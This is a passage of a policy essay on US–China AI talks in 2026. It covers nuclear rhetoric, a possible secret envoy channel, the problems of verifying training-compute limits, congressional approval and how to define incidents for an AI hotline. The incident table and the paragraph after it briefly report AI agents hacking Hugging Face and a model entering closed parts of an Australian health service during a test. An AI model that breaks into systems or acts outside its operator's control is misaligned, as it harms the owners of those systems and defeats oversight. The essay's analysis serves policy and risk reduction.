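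Bessent argued that keeping humans involved had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. These positions are consistent because a country can race to build better models and still require an officer to approve an attack. But the faster one side's systems can plan and fight, the more the other side will resent waiting for human approval.

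### Nuclear weapons and global rules

Trump's claims about nuclear weapons also call for caution. After the Beijing summit in May he said he had received a positive response on "denuclearization", a word he has used for cuts in the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, did not mention nuclear arms control. Perhaps Trump took an agreeable remark from Xi as a commitment. China has long supported the complete abolition of nuclear weapons as a distant goal, so Xi could have endorsed the idea without offering to negotiate about his own forces.

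The later Chinese releases do not support a larger claim. The September release dealt with Iran's nuclear programme, and the November one did not mention nuclear weapons. The word "denuclearization" adds to the confusion because diplomats also use it for North Korea. IANS reported that the White House had not explained what the leaders discussed about North Korea in September, despite questions about whether they still shared the goal of disarming it.

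Trump's government also opposes international rules on AI. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". That position is compatible with exchanging views with one rival, and with an incident channel, which would oblige a government to give a warning but leave its companies free to build what they like. It would conflict with the dialogue only if the two governments tried to turn shared test methods into requirements. In Geneva, by contrast, China wanted the United Nations to lead, so the two sides still disagree about whether to have rules and who should make them.

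### The November session and Miami

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, and in his speech on 10 November he said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after that meeting, the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still appeared beside a caption describing the next session as scheduled for November. By early December no report of a separate session had emerged.

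Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen. Or the two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange, since IANS had read the September fact sheet as referring to the Shenzhen summit. That would have left little time for the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had promised, which is work for specialists. The session may also have been postponed, possibly because of the new chip restrictions, though nothing published connects the two.

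Washington's lack of interest had held up AI talks in 2025, and Trump could change that himself. Trump and Xi also gave Bessent and He Lifeng a reason to agree on the incident channel within a week. The leaders' enthusiasm will not settle the remaining details. Someone still has to write down what counts as an incident, which office will take the call at night, and what its officials may do next.

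Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main unfinished business is tariffs, including the cuts on some $30 billion of goods from each side and the future of the trade truce. The G20 seems unlikely to issue a broad statement on AI, because Washington has asked the group not to govern the technology. Trump and Xi could still publish a shared text on military decisions or name the people who will run the incident channel. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

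## Could a secret channel or a leaders' deal limit AI?

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has agreed to limit what his country's companies may build. The argument for seeking such a limit through a private channel, as Nixon did with missiles, assumes that each government has something the other wants enough to make concessions for, and that each leader has an envoy who can speak for him. It also assumes that the envoys can keep their talks secret until they have a bargain, and that both governments can then check the result and get it accepted at home.

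### What could the two sides trade?

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has proposed the most ambitious bargain. He supported the American chip controls in 2023 but changed his mind after visiting China in 2026. In an interview with The Wire China, he called for an AI version of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. Both governments would review models before release, much as drug regulators review medicines. They would also stop companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, the numerical settings that let anyone run a copy. In exchange, Mallaby would consider loosening the chip controls, which he thinks have left China only about six months behind.

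Beijing would give something up in such a trade, because Chinese companies publish the weights of nearly all their models and have used this openness to win customers abroad. But Beijing may come to want restrictions anyway. One Chinese chief executive told Mallaby he was unsure how much longer his company could keep its models open. Mallaby expects the government to restrict any Chinese model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, though he thinks Beijing might ban it only at home and let companies publish it for foreigners.

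Other Americans who favour talks, including Singer, oppose any deal that exchanges chips for safety promises. Singer wants a narrow dialogue on extreme risks. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in Biden's White House, told Mallaby that the shortage of chips will hurt China more as models need more computing power. If he is right, Washington would be trading away an advantage that is still growing. Trump seems to oppose such a deal for now. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent praised his "very firm line" on chips, according to AsiaOne.

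Beijing may not value the chips as highly as Mallaby assumes. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity". But the paper, written by three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre, also doubts that China will build critical computing systems on supplies it considers insecure. Washington would want to be able to stop deliveries if China broke its promises, and Beijing is trying to escape that kind of dependence.

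A limit on the overall pace of AI development would be even harder to get in exchange for trade concessions. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A government that believes this cannot accept soybeans or tariff cuts in return for falling behind. The first premise therefore holds for particular dangers, such as publishing a model that helps criminals break into banks, but not yet for the race as a whole.

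### Delay, concessions or a trap

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose cooperating without bargaining. Specialists would share ways of testing models and reducing a short list of risks, and neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. They cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, arguing that Biden and Xi negotiated only when and how to announce a policy each already favoured. That understates the difficulty, since Chinese officials had refused the same principle six months earlier. Sullivan supports leader-level talks because he thinks even a modest agreement makes the next one easier.

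Some American sceptics expect China to use any talks to gain time. China Books Review's *Before parity* doubts that the two countries can have a credible conversation about controlling AI until China's capabilities match America's, as the Soviet Union's nuclear forces eventually did. The essay still recommends some narrow steps. For instance, the owner of a new model that crossed an agreed capability threshold would give the other side time to repair its defences. Washington could also let Anthropic's engineers use Mythos to look for flaws in the software of a few important Chinese companies, in exchange for Chinese restraint in cyberspace. However, Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the subject off the agenda.

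Chinese commentators suspect the Americans of much the same thing. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, told readers in July to expect "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times. He thought Washington would concede nothing on technology and wanted rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage. The Fudan paper is more optimistic about dialogue, but it cites Bessent's remark in May that the United States would put its "best practices" and "values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials who already suspect a trap may see an American offer to share testing methods as an attempt to write China's regulations.

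Each side has real evidence for its suspicions. A private channel would let the governments discuss these suspicions, but it could deepen them if one government later denied what its envoy had said.

### Who could play Dobrynin's part?

Dobrynin lived in Washington, saw Kissinger whenever he liked and could get an answer from the Politburo. Three senior Chinese officials have some of these advantages. Wang Yi ran the private channel with Sullivan and heads the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission, which Xi chairs. He Lifeng already meets Bessent regularly and has known Xi for decades. Cai Qi sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, and runs its General Office, which makes him something like Xi's chief of staff. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai to the AI talks.

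None of them could improvise as Kissinger did when he was "thinking out loud" about submarines. Xi makes major decisions through Party commissions that bring several ministries together, and an official who floated an unapproved concession would take a serious personal risk. Authority over AI is also split among several institutions. The Cyberspace Administration regulates models, other ministries handle industry and science, and the armed forces answer to Xi through a separate commission. Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, Sun Xiaobo, is also its head of arms control. He would know how to negotiate a text but could hardly commit the other institutions to it.

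These limits need not prevent a secret channel from working, because Dobrynin also had to refer back to the Politburo. A Chinese envoy would similarly carry proposals to Xi and bring back answers that the important institutions had already seen. This would be slow, but the answers would probably be reliable. The Party will choose new leaders at its 2027 congress, so the envoy might not stay in office long enough to deal with disputes about the text.

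A secret channel would suit Beijing. An expert interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said that China tends to use private bilateral channels for substantive talks and multilateral meetings for publicity. When China has no direct line, it often turns to go-betweens, as it did in the early 1970s.

On the American side, Bessent comes closest to Kissinger's role. He meets He Lifeng, travels with Trump and can describe the president's wishes with some authority. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said in his November speech that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defined relations between their countries. That helps an envoy while the two men get along, but it also means an angry post from the president could end the negotiation overnight.

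### Secrecy and the unofficial dialogues

Washington has not kept its plans for AI talks secret. The Wall Street Journal reported before the May summit that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks. On 21 July, Reuters disclosed the plan for the September session, and Trump confirmed it two days later. Those leaks did no visible harm because the governments were only planning to talk. If news leaked that Washington was offering chips, Congress might block the offer before Beijing answered.

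Much private discussion has already taken place outside government. Henry Kissinger went to Beijing in July 2023, aged 100, and met Xi. That October he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* urging Biden and Xi to discuss AI face to face. They wanted each leader to explain how he saw the dangers and what he was doing to control his own country's companies. American and Chinese scientists would then form an advisory group to prepare further talks. Biden and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met at Woodside the next month, two weeks before Kissinger died. The essay may have made the idea more respectable, but officials were already preparing the summit, so it is hard to credit Kissinger and Allison with the result.

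Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023, the *Financial Times* reported in January 2024. In March 2024 leading Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines". They said, for example, that no AI system should help people make weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted the list.

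Unofficial groups are better at preparing ideas. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* sets out several ways for governments to decide which military uses of AI to deal with first, such as by how soon a system will be ready, how likely it is to cause a crisis or how badly it could hurt civilians. Chinese and American researchers also have more technical common ground than they did in 2023. According to Singer, Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

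Mallaby's own visit shows how little such contacts can prove. He had about thirty conversations on AI in eight days, and people raised safety without prompting. But his Chinese translator told him not to take conversations with the elite as a sign that the Communist Party was willing to do anything but accelerate.

### The engineers outside the room

In 1971, Kissinger could get facts about missiles from the American government, which owned the US missiles and photographed the Soviet ones from space. Today, private companies build the most advanced AI models and know far more about them than the US or Chinese government does. American officials often learn of a failure only because a company reports it. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the US government only encourages companies to hand over models for testing, and that some of this year's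 break-ins came to light months afterwards.

A secret negotiation would make this ignorance worse. The envoy could not ask the leading laboratories for advice without telling several rivals about the talks, and if he asked only one, it might help him write rules that hurt the others. Singer wants officials to work closely with the companies while remembering that the companies have their own interests. That advice is sensible for an open dialogue but would be very difficult to follow in secret talks.

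Suppose two envoys agreed that nobody could use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model, the level at which a 2023 order by Biden required companies to report to the government. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a company might use 40 per cent of that capacity. In May, according to the Fudan paper, Washington had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 of these chips to each of about ten Chinese companies. With 75,000 chips, a company could perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the limit in about 39 days.

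Inspectors could count the chips, and satellites can find large data centres. But a data centre would look much the same from outside whether its chips spent those 39 days answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To tell the difference, inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had computed, without being able to copy the company's model or read its customers' data. They would also have to check that the company had not split the work between several sites or rented chips in a third country.

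The limit would also weaken over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. An envoy might miss this problem, which an engineer would see immediately.

In a debate with Mallaby, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith objected more broadly that inspectors can distinguish a nuclear weapon from a civilian reactor, whereas the same AI model may help one person repair software and another attack it. Some promises would still be fairly easy to check. If the two governments agreed not to let companies publish the weights of certain models, anybody with an internet connection could detect a violation. The two governments would need only a common test to decide which models the rule covered. Governments can therefore verify limits on publishing models much sooner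 than limits on training them.

### Approval in Washington

An incident channel or a statement of principle needs no treaty. Reagan's government set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center with the Soviet Union in 1987 by executive agreement, and Trump could do the same for AI. A binding limit would be harder, because a 1961 law bars the president from committing the United States to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or authorisation from Congress. Nobody has settled whether the law would cover a general-purpose AI model that the armed forces also use.

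Trump would also need power over the companies, and he already has some. MacCarthy and Schonander write that in June the government used an export control order to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and that Anthropic temporarily withdrew one of them from the public. But export law controls who abroad may use a model, and no statute plainly lets the president order a company to stop training one at home. A limit on training would therefore probably need new legislation, even if the agreement itself did not.

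Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They could hold hearings on the AI talks and demand documents, which would make a secret bargain riskier for the White House. They might still support limits on AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) mentions a House bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems and a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt development. But members of both parties want tighter chip controls, so a trade involving chips could lose votes that a safety agreement alone would win. A treaty would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and therefore strong Republican support. Trump has rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

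Leaders could not keep a deal secret from Congress for long. American law requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements, including some that are not legally binding, though it may classify them. An agreement that changed how companies release their products would become obvious anyway. Xi would not have to persuade a Senate, but he would need Chinese companies and local officials to obey rules that might lose them business.

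### When should one side warn the other?

The incident channel is a good test of what leaders can settle, because both have accepted it in principle but neither has defined an incident. Bessent's original proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest defining an incident more strictly, as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and so endangers life or property badly enough to require an urgent, large-scale response.

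A third possible rule would require a warning whenever an AI system has been stolen or is acting outside its operator's control, and could reach the other country's computers or forces.

| Event | Could affect national security | Karson and Koh's definition | Out of control and able to reach the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | Arguable | Probably not | Yes, until contained |
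| An OpenAI model enters closed parts of an Australian health statistics service in a test | Arguable | Probably not | Yes, until contained |
| Criminals steal a powerful model and spread it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An American drone swarm loses contact with one of its members in the South China Sea | Yes | Only if it endangers people | Yes |
| An AI-written report wrongly says that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear weapons parts | Yes | Only if forces act on it | No |

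The Australian case happened in June, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. The drone is a hypothetical from a 2024 proposal in Lawfare. The ship is real, and Biddle, citing CNN, writes that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce the report last spring, and that the military hurriedly prepared to intercept the vessel by force.

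The ship case shows a gap in the third rule. A person had asked a model for a report and other people had believed it, so nothing had escaped anyone's control. Washington would also have been very reluctant to tell Beijing about the mistake. A rule on AI incidents cannot do much about this kind of mistake. Such mistakes call for better checks inside the armed forces and a military line that officers can use before anyone boards a ship.

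For escaped or stolen systems, the third rule seems the best starting point. It would produce more warnings than Karson and Koh's rule, so the two sides could use a routine written notice for contained incidents and an urgent call for the rest. Regular notices would also give the staff practice. The first message would need to include only the system's identity, when the trouble began and whether anyone had stopped it. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers already exchange short messages in fixed formats around the clock. By contrast, according to Karson and Koh, calls on the existing telephone line between the American and Chinese defence ministries need 48 hours' notice.

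Specialists would have to define "outside its operator's control" and decide how sure a company must be before it reports. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a threshold works only if the people expected to apply it have the necessary data. Washington, for example, cannot warn Beijing about an escape that OpenAI has not reported. The deadline should therefore start when a government learns of the incident, and each country would need a domestic rule requiring companies to tell it quickly. Godek and Elmgren propose in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that the working groups include industry representatives and that both sides review each incident afterwards.

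Trump and Xi could also declare in a sentence that a warning is not an admission of guilt, which would make officials less afraid to send one. In another sentence, they could promise to keep the line open during other disputes. That promise needs Xi's authority in particular, because China left American hotline calls unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Technical staff cannot answer a call during a crisis over Taiwan if their leaders have told them to ignore it.

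The two governments should publish the threshold so that companies know what rule to follow. They should keep most individual warnings confidential, at least until engineers have repaired the flaw, because the details could help other attackers. A secret envoy would be most useful for a question that neither leader can safely raise in public, such as whether Beijing would stop companies from publishing dangerous models in return for a limited supply of chips. If Beijing agreed, the envoys would have to bring engineers into the talks before the two sides put in writing which models and how many chips the deal covers.
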